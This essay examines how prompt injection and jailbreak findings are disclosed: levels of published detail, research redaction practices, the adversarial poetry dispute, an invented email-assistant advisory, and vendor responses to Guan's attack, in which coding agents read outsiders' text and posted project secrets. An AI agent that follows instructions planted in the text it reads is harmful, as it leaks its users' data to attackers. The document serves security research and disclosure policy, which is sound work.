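The Cyentia study compared exploit code released before a patch with exploit code released afterwards. The same comparison can be made for an injection attack that depends on one product's mistake, since the vendor can correct the mistake before the details are published. A general method of persuading models to follow a stranger's instructions has no equivalent patch, so if the evidence from software applies to it at all, publishing it always counts as release before a patch.

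Exploit code and payloads also become outdated in different ways. A software exploit can keep working for years on computers whose owners haven't installed the patch. In the Cyentia study, organisations took about 900 days to fix half of the flaws in their Linux and SAP products, but only about 22 days to fix half of those in Google and Microsoft products. A company that runs a hosted assistant can change it for everyone overnight, so an old payload may have no unpatched copies left to attack. But someone can reword the payload to work on the new version, which is usually much easier than finding another software flaw.

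An injection payload's results are also less predictable than a software exploit's. An exploit that works on one copy of a program will often work on identical copies, whereas an injection may succeed once and fail the next time. This makes a single published payload less reliable for a criminal. It also makes a fix harder to check, because a vendor that runs the payload ten times without success can't be sure that an eleventh attempt will fail.

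Prompt injection may be more comparable to SQL injection than to the average exploit. Both often consist of text that a person can type, and attackers can do a lot with only a general understanding of either method. That suggests withholding payloads would prevent fewer attacks than withholding complicated exploit code. But developers who read about SQL injection could reliably protect their websites from it, whereas those who read about prompt injection can restrict permissions but can't make the model itself safe.

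The type of evidence also differs between software flaws and prompt injection. In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel compared the timing of attacks on 63 software flaws with the dates of disclosure. They used DScope, a large set of internet addresses that interact with attackers and record what they send. A similar test for prompt injection would need decoy mailboxes and documents, read by agents whose every action the researchers could follow, and scans of public web pages can't replace that setup.

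### Do novices already know?

The crude injection attempts that Google found on the public web are hard to reconcile with the argument that attackers already know how to carry out these attacks. Many of the people planting injections evidently did not know better methods or did not care to use them.

This evidence doesn't give Cox's side much support either. Researchers had published better data theft prompts in 2025, and few people seem to have copied them, at least in the places Google could check. Criminals may not have needed them, since Proofpoint's researchers suspect that deceiving people directly still works well enough. If so, publication has done little harm so far mainly because criminals had little use for the prompts, and this could change as agents gain access to more money and data.

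IBM's Fussell warns that AI models learn from the blog posts and code that security researchers publish. Six years ago, a novice who read about a new technique still had to set up a test system and work through many failures, which gave defenders time to respond. A model can now do much of that work. Withholding a prompt injection payload but publishing a detailed explanation may therefore protect less than it once did, because a novice can ask a model to write the payload.

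But a model that can rebuild an attack from an explanation may also be able to find attacks without one. Miessler predicted in 2025 that almost any attacker could soon create automated injection tools with a single request. By mid-2026 criminals could rent software that wrote injections, though Proofpoint doubted that all of it worked.

In the earlier example of 1,000 would-be attackers, suppose AI raises the number who could rebuild the attack from an explanation from 250 to 700. If the number who could discover it alone stays at 50, publishing the explanation helps 650 people instead of 200. If the number who could discover it alone rises to 600, publishing helps only 100. Whether AI makes publishing more dangerous therefore depends on which number it raises more, and that may vary by attack. A model can easily invent a simple request hidden in an email, but a chain like EchoLeak is harder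 to find without access to the product and time to test it, because it depends on details of one company's software.

Fussell expects researchers to respond by moving their newest work into private groups, where AI companies can't collect it for training. He thinks this would keep professional techniques useful for longer and give trusted defenders better information. Newcomers would also find it harder to enter the field, and vendors that build their detectors from public research would have to pay for private partnerships instead.

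## How much detail should a public description give?

A researcher who finds a prompt injection flaw can choose how much detail to publish. They can say nothing, describe the flaw in one sentence, release a program that exploits it automatically, or stop at several points in between, and each added level of detail helps different people.

### From a general warning to an attack generator

The least detailed description gives only the class of flaw, for example that an email assistant can follow instructions in the messages it reads. Developers can then check who can write text that their products read. Attackers gain almost nothing, because the idea has been public since 2022.

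A fuller description names the affected product and the impact, such as the theft of a user's mail. This lets customers judge whether they are exposed and how urgently they need to act. Attackers also learn that the product is worth trying and what a successful attack could achieve. That can save an expert a lot of searching, but it still doesn't give a novice an attack to use.

The researcher can also explain the conditions that make the attack possible, meaning what the assistant reads, what private data it can reach and what it can do without approval. An administrator can remove one of these conditions without waiting for the vendor, and other developers can look for the same combination in their own products. A competent attacker also benefits, because knowing the conditions rules out many approaches that would fail and may be enough to rebuild the attack.

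If a researcher publishes the exact payload, testers can run the same attack before and after a fix. Most customers have no use for the wording, but novice attackers can simply paste it.

A large library of payloads lets developers test whether a detector recognises attacks in general or only familiar wording. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested 11 detectors on legal contracts with added instructions for an AI reviewer. Two detectors did far worse on a second set of attacks with different wording, which testing with a single payload could not have revealed. But an attacker can also try the payloads in such a library until one works, and switch to another if the vendor blocks it.

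A tool that generates attacks gives defenders their hardest test because it can adapt to each defence, but it also gives attackers new payloads after every fix. Governments have tried to restrict comparable tools for breaking into computers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that a 2013 amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, put intrusion software under export control. Researchers and major vendors opposed the change between 2015 and 2017.

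### Where published catalogues fall

Attack catalogues span most of these levels. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, one of the best-known public catalogues of attacks on AI systems.

| Type of publication | What it usually contains | Most detailed level it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's guidance | Types of injection, short scenarios and protective measures | Conditions |
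| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, mitigations and case studies, some on named products | Conditions |
| Academic taxonomies | Categories of attack, often with an example of each | Exact payload |
| Benchmarks | Tasks, injections to test them with and a scoring program | Payload library |
| Public prompt collections | Prompts that people have used in attacks | Payload library |
| Attack frameworks | Software that writes or runs attacks | Attack generator |

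The type of publication is only a rough guide. A taxonomy can leave out its examples, and a benchmark can keep its injections private. A publication can also give partial examples. Khodayari and colleagues listed the most common injections they had found on the web but replaced details such as the topic and the web address with placeholders. Readers can still see how each type of injection works, though anyone could fill in the placeholders, and these injections were crude to begin with.

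A prompt collection can also include attack results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a public repository of jailbreaks that stores each prompt with the model's response, a verdict on whether it worked, the attack's success rate and the number of attempts. This information lets researchers compare methods fairly, but it would also help an attacker choose one. The work acknowledges that the field has hesitated to release such material, but argues that developers can use it to train models to resist attacks. That is a real benefit, though it comes with the harm to testing that Libert and Henselmans describe.

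Collecting material that is already public can be risky, because it saves attackers the work of finding and sorting it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) examined exploit code that anyone can find on GitHub, but restricted access to the compiled set to limit the benefit to attackers. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) also gathered public material from GitHub, in this case hidden text addressed to AI systems, some of it live attacks. Apart from removing usernames and passwords, it released the text as found, because developers would otherwise be unable to test their agents against real attacks. It warned users never to give the text to an agent that can take actions.

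The second decision is easier to defend when the attacks are few and crude, as those on the public web mostly appear to be. A sorted set of thousands of working exploits would save an attacker much more effort.

Published descriptions are also becoming easier to turn into tools. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) and *Paper2Skill* (2026) both describe systems that turn published jailbreak papers into tests a computer can run. *Paper2Skill* therefore recommends reviewing each item before release and setting access conditions according to its risk.

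### What researchers release

Many earlier researchers did not discuss how much detail to publish. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language software. They found that 41 did not discuss ethics and none reported warning a vendor before publication. In 36% of the papers, the researchers either released no code or linked to an empty or missing page.

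Lent and colleagues warn that leaving code out of a paper can favour criminals, who may exploit a weakness while defenders are still rebuilding the attack to study it. This mainly helps criminals who can rebuild the attack faster than defenders. The survey is also an imperfect guide to prompt injection because its search terms covered other kinds of attack. Many of the papers it reviewed attacked old models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, which partly explains why nobody reported contacting a vendor.

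Several papers from 2025 and 2026 explain their decisions in more detail, though such papers may not be typical. The simplest approach is redaction. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks against models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names the general strategies that worked but omits the exact prompts. The stated reason is that the wording could help attackers without a comparable benefit to research.

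Some researchers redact the attack but publish the defence. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware, publishes its entire defensive system but describes the attacking program only in outline. It also promises a version of the attack generator with the parts needed for real use left out entirely, so that nobody can switch them back on.

Failure-First's *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?* gives a more systematic method. Failure-First, a research project that has catalogued 82 jailbreak techniques, scores each finding on five questions before publishing it:

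- Is the technique already public?
- How much practical detail would the publication give?
- Could someone use it to automate attacks on a large scale?
- Is the benefit to defenders in proportion to the risk?
- Can defenders act on the information?

Failure-First also built a program that rewrites attack prompts and keeps the most effective versions. It described publicly what the program could and could not find, but kept the code and starting prompts private. The score still depends on judgement, as the project admits, but the questions make it easier for others to see why it withheld something.

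Other researchers delay publishing the sensitive parts. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, studied attacks on agents that make recommendations. They gave vendors at least 90 days before releasing any materials, and their paper contains one shortened example of each type of attack. Researchers will be able to request the full set afterwards. The paper also includes the complete defence, an instruction that developers can add to their agents without waiting for the attacks to become available.

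Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues published *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) before they had finished notifying vendors, so they withheld their dataset, their attack generator and product-specific details. They plan to share the generator only with vetted researchers who ask for it.

Access on request is a sensible compromise, but a researcher who doubts a result usually has to ask permission from the people who produced it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) promises a restricted repository and a careful review of each request, but doesn't explain who will do the reviewing. Requests may also go unanswered once the authors lose interest in the project, while a public repository can remain available.

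At the other end of the scale, *GitInject* (2026) released working payloads and a program that runs them. The researchers had used only their own accounts to attack AI systems that automatically build and test software, and they waited until the agreed disclosure period had ended before publishing. But they only described one proposed attack, without testing it or including it in their results, because it required material they considered unethical and illegal to produce.

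Heimann and colleagues released their contract attacks along with harmless passages, which let other developers check whether a detector responds to attacks specifically or to any edit. *The Devil is in the Context* also comes with the materials for generating its test cases, though it acknowledges that attackers could reuse them.

Sometimes an analysis needs the exact text of an attack. *Blind Compliance* (2026) compares the language of a well-known jailbreak with the way abusers control their partners, and it reproduces the jailbreak on the grounds that the argument could not be made without it. The jailbreak was already circulating widely, so reprinting it gave attackers little.

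A researcher can also publish a deliberately weak tool. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests whether injection detectors fail when someone rewords an attack. Its author released the test software and a simple rewording program, but did not optimise the program to defeat the detectors. Other researchers can reproduce the main finding, and a skilled attacker could probably build a more effective program.

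### The reproducibility objection

The clearest dispute over withholding details concerns a study of jailbreaks written as poems. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems containing harmful requests and tried them on 25 models. On average, the models gave an unsafe answer 62% of the time. The researchers withheld the poems and printed a harmless verse about baking a cake to show the structure.

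Bruce Schneier rejected the researchers' security argument for withholding their poems in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a post on Schneier on Security, where he wrote, "They should release their data." Without the poems, nobody else can check whether each request was harmful, the answers were unsafe, or a model has since improved.

The paper's text gives a success rate of 45 to 55% against Anthropic's Claude models, but its results table lists 10%, 35% and 45% for the three it tested. The discrepancy looks like a mistake in writing up the results rather than in the experiment, but readers can't rerun the test to check.

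The researchers used open models to judge the answers so that others could replicate and audit the work. This makes the judging easier to repeat, but only for someone who has prompts to test. In a second experiment, a model turned 1,200 prompts from an established safety benchmark into verse, using five of the withheld poems as examples of style. Outsiders therefore can't repeat this part exactly either.

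In a WIRED interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the researchers called the verse too dangerous to share but also said that writing it was "probably easier than one might think". Landymore reports in *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* that Prandi, one of the researchers, described it as something "almost everybody can do". If that is true, withholding 20 poems protects the public less than it seems to, though it still prevents people from copying tested examples, some of which concerned weapons. The case for secrecy is stronger here than for many prompt injections, because a successful jailbreak may produce dangerous instructions without access to anyone's data.

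Other researchers can write their own poems, but a lower success rate might only mean that their poems were worse. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which unsafe answers rose from about 10% for ordinary prompts to 47% for poems. Bisconti's team found a rise from 8% to 43% in their second experiment. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies used the same benchmark, the same model to write the poems and the same three models as judges, so an error in any of these could affect both results.

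*Chasing Shadows* (2025) looked for nine common problems that can undermine research involving language models, and found at least one in each of the 72 peer-reviewed papers it examined. A paper with one of these problems can still reach the right conclusion, but the finding is a good reason to check success rates rather than accept them on trust.

Publishing the prompts may not be enough to let others check a result, because a company can change a hosted model at any time. So *SoK* (2025), which presents a framework for testing attacks and defences, treats results on such models as measurements from a particular date. A team that reruns the same prompts a year later may get a different result even if the original was correct. To check the original result, the team would also need the original responses.

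Schneier is right that outsiders need the data to verify the claim, but it doesn't have to be public for them to do so. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that researchers preserve what an auditor would need while handling sensitive outputs carefully. An independent team could receive the poems, responses and verdicts privately, rerun a sample and publish its findings. Readers would have to trust that team, but they would no longer depend entirely on the researchers who made the claim.

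### An invented advisory

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in Fernmail Assistant, an imaginary product that answers questions about a user's email. They could begin with the class of flaw:

> Some AI email assistants follow instructions in the messages they read, so an outsider could make an assistant act against its user's wishes.

A company administrator can list the assistants staff use, ask the vendors what protection they offer and remove unneeded permissions. But they can't tell whether Fernmail is affected, so they might switch off every assistant unnecessarily or assume the warning doesn't apply to them.

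The researcher could add the product and the impact:

> Fernmail Assistant 3.1 and earlier can send a user's private email to an outsider. The user does not have to open the outsider's message. Version 3.2 fixes the problem.

The administrator can now check the version number, install the update and treat it as urgent. If they can't update immediately, they can switch the assistant off. They can also start checking whether mail was stolen, but they don't know what signs to look for.

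Finally, the researcher could explain the conditions:

> The attack requires an assistant that reads mail from outside the company, can search the whole mailbox and can email new recipients without approval. All three settings are on by default.

The company can now keep using the older version more safely, without needing the payload. The administrator could require approval for new recipients or stop the assistant from reading outside mail. They can also search the records for messages the assistant sent to unfamiliar addresses, and check whether other assistants have the same three settings.

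A tester can also do a lot without a detailed public description. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes a way to test, without exposing other people to an attack, whether outside text reaches a tool. The researchers put a harmless marker in an outside source that they control. If the tool retrieves the marker, they remove it from the source and test the injection only on their own computer.

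For Fernmail, the tester could email a made-up word to a test account and ask the assistant about recent messages. If the word appears in the answer, the assistant is reading outside mail. Acting as the user, the tester could then tell the assistant to email a new address and check whether it asks for approval first. If version 3.2 always asks, and ordinary software enforces that rule, the tester has confirmed the fix without the payload.

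If all three settings still work as before, the vendor may instead have retrained the model or added a detector. The tester can't use the marker to measure how well such a fix works, because the marker contains no instruction for the model to resist. The tester could write a new payload, but even repeated failures would reveal little about whether the original still works. To check that, the tester needs the original payload, which the researcher or vendor could supply privately.

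## How are prompt injection flaws reported and made public?

A researcher who finds a prompt injection flaw has to decide whom to tell first and how long to wait before telling everyone else. Most researchers follow a procedure that the software industry developed for ordinary flaws. It works well for some prompt injections but badly when several vendors share a flaw or nobody can fully fix it.

### From a private report to a public advisory

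In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor about the flaw first and the public only after a fix or an agreed delay. The delay, called an embargo, gives the vendor time to confirm the flaw, write a fix and send it to customers. The vendor then publishes an advisory, a notice of which versions have the flaw, how serious it is and what customers should do. A CVE number gives everyone the same name for the flaw, so a company can check whether any of its software is listed in the CVE register. Many vendors also pay the researcher a reward, called a bug bounty.

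An embargo with no end date would let a vendor put off publication forever, so many researchers set a deadline. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes the usual terms. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. It then waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. A vendor can ask for 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, allows 120 days.

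Suppose a researcher reports the flaw in the imaginary Fernmail Assistant on 1 March under Project Zero's rules. If Fernmail releases version 3.2 on 20 April, the researcher publishes the details on 20 May. If Fernmail releases nothing and gets no extension, the researcher publishes on 30 May.

These rules rely on everyone being able to recognise a fix. Fernmail could meet the deadline with an update that blocks only the exact wording in the researcher's report. The researcher would then publish the details while a reworded attack still worked.

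### Why some researchers publish first

In full disclosure, the researcher publishes the details without telling the vendor first. Happe and Cito trace the practice to the early 2000s, when software vendors often delayed publication and sometimes threatened to sue people who reported flaws. Full disclosure puts pressure on the vendor and warns customers immediately, but attackers get the details before there is a fix. Researchers often turn to it after a bad experience with private reporting.

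Coordinated disclosure used to be called "responsible disclosure", the term OpenAI borrowed when it held back GPT-2. The industry now prefers "coordinated" because the older name implied that publishing any other way was irresponsible.

Some of the conditions that led to full disclosure have returned with AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that even experienced AI researchers had trouble working out where to send a report, and that many jailbreaks ended up on social media. Other researchers know where to report but doubt that it helps. Bargury, for example, objects that vendors block the reported prompt and then call the problem fixed.

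### The first report, to OpenAI

The first known private report of prompt injection came from Preamble, a company that sells AI safety tools. One of its researchers, Jon Cefalu, found the flaw in GPT-3 in May 2022, four months before Goodside's posts made it widely known.

| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 May | Preamble emails OpenAI, which confirms receipt within 30 minutes |
| 4 May | Preamble sends more examples |
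| 13 May | A Twitter user asks publicly about "a prompt-injection attack" |
| 19 May | Preamble sends OpenAI ideas for reducing the risk |
| 5 September | Preamble's team posts a research paper about the flaw |
| 11–12 September | Goodside posts his examples and Willison writes about them |
| 15 September | Twitter users hijack the remote work bot |
| 22 September | Preamble publishes its May report |

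The dates of the three May messages to OpenAI come from Preamble, which has published an image of its first email. Selvi (2022) gave the same order of events in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a December 2022 guide from the security company NCC Group, but he cited Preamble's account. The September paper, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, is better evidence that the team knew about the flaw before Goodside's posts, because the server that hosts it recorded the date. In its abstract, Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) announced "a major security vulnerability" in the public release of GPT-3, without using the term prompt injection.

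Cefalu explained the decision to publish in a comment on Schneier on Security (2022). He mentioned that month's news coverage and that people had begun to use the attack in the wild. By then the flaw was no longer secret, and Preamble also wanted credit for finding it first.

The flaw was kept private for 142 days, which seems to have achieved little. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* acknowledges that the flaw had no quick, easy fix and was still there when other researchers found it. Secrecy also failed to stop the idea from spreading, since someone named it publicly ten days after the report.

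OpenAI had more than four months' warning, which it could have used to start work on defences. But developers building products on GPT-3 could not learn about the report while both companies kept quiet. A 90-day deadline would have expired on 1 August, about six weeks before Goodside's posts. Publishing the report then would not have produced a fix, but developers could have decided not to give GPT-3 access to anything valuable.

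### What vendors will accept

Preamble approached a company that had no established way of handling such a flaw, and many AI companies still have none. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting any security flaw, 120 had a channel but did not mention AI in their policies, and only 48 explicitly addressed AI flaws.

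Piao and colleagues found that when policies specified whether an issue was in scope, they included prompt injection 71% of the time and jailbreaking 27%. They included hallucination, in which a model makes something up, 17% of the time.

The difference makes sense if a vendor judges a flaw by its result. In this view, which Piao and colleagues describe, a command that leaks private data is a security flaw whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. A jailbreak may produce an objectionable answer without exposing anyone's data, so a security team may consider it outside its responsibility. A vendor may therefore respond differently to a researcher who makes an assistant tell a planted joke than to one who uses the same weakness to steal a file.

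Even where a reporting channel exists, it may be hard to use. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously, and nine provided for public disclosure. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest 53. Google divided attacks using prompts into four categories. It accepted three of them in its vulnerability programme and sent content violations to a different channel. A researcher therefore has to classify a flaw correctly before reporting it, sometimes without knowing what an attacker could do with it.

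### Three bounties and no CVEs

A vendor can accept a report, confirm the flaw and pay a bounty without telling customers. In the clearest case, made public in April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, attacked three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and the Copilot agent from Microsoft-owned GitHub.

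All three agents worked with GitHub Actions, a service that runs tasks automatically when something happens in a software project. When an outsider proposed a change or reported a bug, the agent would read the text and could follow any instructions in it, including instructions to post the project's secret keys where the outsider could see them. With Copilot, someone on the project had to assign the task to the agent, but the other two could start without any action by the victim. The attack worked because the agents had access to secrets and powerful tools while reading text that anyone could write.

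The vendors responded differently, according to *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* (SecurityWeek) and *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, The Register, 2026).

| Vendor | Bounty | Assessment | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | Blocked one tool and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Confirmed | Added protective wording to the system prompt |
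| GitHub | $500 | A known limitation of the architecture | No specific fix reported |

Guan told Lyons that none of the three companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported the same. The companies did not answer Lyons's questions, so Guan is the main source for the claim. He reported the flaws, so he is in a good position to know, and any of the companies could have disproved him by pointing to an entry in the public register.

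Guan was concerned about users who had set their projects to keep using a particular version of an agent. Developers often do this so that an update can't break their software unexpectedly, but it also means they don't automatically get a fix. "If they don't publish an advisory, those users may never know they are vulnerable", he said.

Anthropic did give some public warning. Lyons quotes its documentation, which says the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted contributions. The documentation also recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve outside contributions before the agent runs. This helps someone installing the tool, but a developer who installed it months earlier has little reason to read the documentation again.

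The vendors could have argued that a CVE is for a specific mistake, and that prompt injection is a general weakness of language models. This is a reasonable objection to a CVE for the underlying flaw, but it is less convincing for a particular agent with version numbers and settings that its users can change. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE even though customers had nothing to install.

An advisory would have needed careful wording because the fixes were narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle with a different payload, though he had not tried a full attack after the fix. Google's agent kept the same tools. Telling customers that updating solved the problem would have given them false confidence. The vendors could instead have listed the conditions that made the attack possible and told customers to remove tools and keys the agent didn't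 need.

### When several vendors share a flaw

Guan first reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025, and GitHub paid him the following March. When several vendors share a flaw and one fixes it before the others, the researcher has to decide when to publish. Attackers can try the method on the remaining vendors if the researcher publishes right away, but waiting for every fix lets the slowest vendor control when the public finds out.

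The researcher may not know who all the vendors are. Guan expected the same attack to work on other agents that read outside text and hold secrets, including ones that handle email or Slack messages. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. The companies that receive a report don't normally pass it on.

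A flaw in ordinary software can also affect many products, since they may contain the same faulty component, but each vendor can look for that component in its code. Two agents may share no code and still be vulnerable to the same injected text, because both use a language model to read it.

### When the model changes

An advisory for ordinary software can list which version has the flaw and which version fixes it, but AI companies can change a hosted model, or the software around it, without giving customers a new version number. Anthropic, for example, says the classifiers guarding one of its models might change over time in response to feedback.

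If a reported payload stops working, the researcher may not know whether the vendor has fixed the flaw or an unrelated update has changed the model's behaviour. A customer who sees only "Claude" or "Gemini" in an advisory can't tell whether it applies to the product they use.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it. Someone may use Claude through Anthropic's website or API, or inside another company's product, such as Cursor. Most of the reporting systems asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. For prompt injection, developers also need to know which tools the model could use.

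### What jailbreak researchers object to

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) is the most detailed recent criticism of AI companies' reporting programmes. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. They write about jailbreaks, so only some of their objections apply to prompt injection. Both have reported jailbreaks themselves, which gives them first-hand knowledge and a personal interest in better treatment.

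They object that many companies offer no official way to report a jailbreak. When they wrote in August, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific way to do so, and researchers had to be accepted into a bounty programme to report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others, including Google DeepMind and Meta, excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, with evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

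This complaint applies less to prompt injection, since vendors accept reports of it far more often. Guan found a reporting channel at all three companies. The complaint would still apply to the many smaller companies that have no channel for security reports, including some that build assistants on the leading developers' models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also criticise non-disclosure agreements, which forbid researchers to discuss what they find. The agreement for Anthropic's weapons-related programme covers jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)" unless the company consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Unlike a normal embargo, which ends after a few months, these agreements have no end date. They may also prevent a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness.

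Guan took bounties from three vendors and then published, so such terms don't govern every injection report. But the objection would apply in full to any injection programme with similar terms. A permanent ban would arguably do more damage for injections than for jailbreaks, because customers can reduce the harm from an injection by changing an assistant's permissions but can do much less about a jailbreak in someone else's hands.

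Vendors grade the severity of flaws in their own products, often without publishing the criteria, and this is the objection that carries over most directly. A company that has advertised its model's resistance to attack has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Guan's three reports show how far vendors' judgements can differ. Anthropic called its flaw critical, while GitHub first said that it knew about the issue and could not reproduce it, then classed it as an architectural limitation and paid for the report. Some difference was reasonable because the products were not identical, but without shared criteria an outsider can't tell how much of it came from the products and how much from the companies.

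Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Complete prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They could also tell governments and any other vendors whose models have the same weakness. Under these rules, a researcher could explain the conditions and impact of a prompt injection attack without releasing the payload.

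### The vendors' reasons

Companies have a good reason to ask for temporary secrecy, because publishing a working attack before it is fixed may help criminals use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge this risk but object to agreements that continue after it has passed.

Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. It says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it asks users to report bad answers inside the product instead. A bug report normally goes to a team that can fix the flaw and close the report. Google argues that nobody can do this for a model's general behaviour, which depends on its training and on policy decisions about what it should say.

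Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute how long the work takes, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried two of Google's reporting tools. Neither had a place to explain the method behind a jailbreak, and one was a thumbs-down button that sent no acknowledgement. A button for rating answers is a poor substitute for an ordinary bug programme, though Google may be right that such a programme doesn't suit these reports well.

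Google's reason applies only partly to injection. Training a model to resist injected instructions also takes long-term work, and GitHub made a similar point when it called Guan's finding an architectural limitation. But a vendor can quickly remove a tool, restrict where data can go or require approval for an action. Google itself accepts most kinds of prompt attack in its vulnerability programme.

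Companies may also have a legal motive for not answering reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that companies might avoid recording their models' risks because the record could later help someone sue them for negligence. This incentive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that it has led a company to ignore a report, and emails could also go unanswered because a safety team is overworked.

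### Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme

Anthropic made some of these changes in 2026 after pressure from the US government. Days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the government had cut off access to it over an alleged jailbreak that reportedly got the model to help with hacking. When Anthropic made the model available again, it opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a website that handles bug reports for companies.

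Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this programme much better than the one for weapons. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic and report it to other vendors. However, it pays nothing and covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anthropic's announcement also named only Fable 5, and newer versions have since come out. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has appointed Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure.

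Alongside the programme, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading these jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reports that it was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Graders score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the results:

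- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different hacking tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

Graders can raise the resulting level, for example when nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other scores.

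On the last measure, a technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that needs months of specialist work to discover, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity on this scale.

The scale fits prompt injection poorly. An email that makes an assistant forward its user's passwords could be very harmful, but it doesn't give the attacker new hacking skills, so the first measure could reduce its score to zero. A scale for injection would have to account for what the assistant could read and do, and whether the victim had to act first. Anthropic also says getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes those prompts itself. Unit 42 put the leak of a system prompt in its highest category, so companies that publish their criteria can still disagree about the same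 outcome.

The shared scale is still useful because vendors, researchers and governments can argue about a particular score instead of a word such as "critical". But Anthropic calls it an early draft, and it leaves the final decision with the company.

### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

Software security already has organisations that can handle part of the disclosure process instead of vendors. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports since 1988. It contacts the vendors whose products have a flaw, arranges an embargo and publishes a notice afterwards. It can publish even if a vendor refuses to cooperate, so a vendor can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely by ignoring the person who found it.

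FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is meant to connect AI researchers to this system. It grew out of a 2024 workshop and a proposal announced in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). The proposal called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and a central body to coordinate disclosure.

A person using FLARE-AI fills in one form on a website. Six fields are compulsory, and others appear only if relevant. The software produces a machine-readable report in a standard format and suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive it. The person can send it to them directly or download it and submit it themselves.

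A report sent to CERT/CC enters VINCE, the centre's system for coordinating work on software flaws. Specialists there review it and decide whether to contact vendors. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the centre can also look for the same weakness in other companies' products, issue CVE numbers and publish notices for users. Guan could have sent one report to CERT/CC, which could have contacted all three of his vendors and issued a CVE even if none of them chose to assign one.

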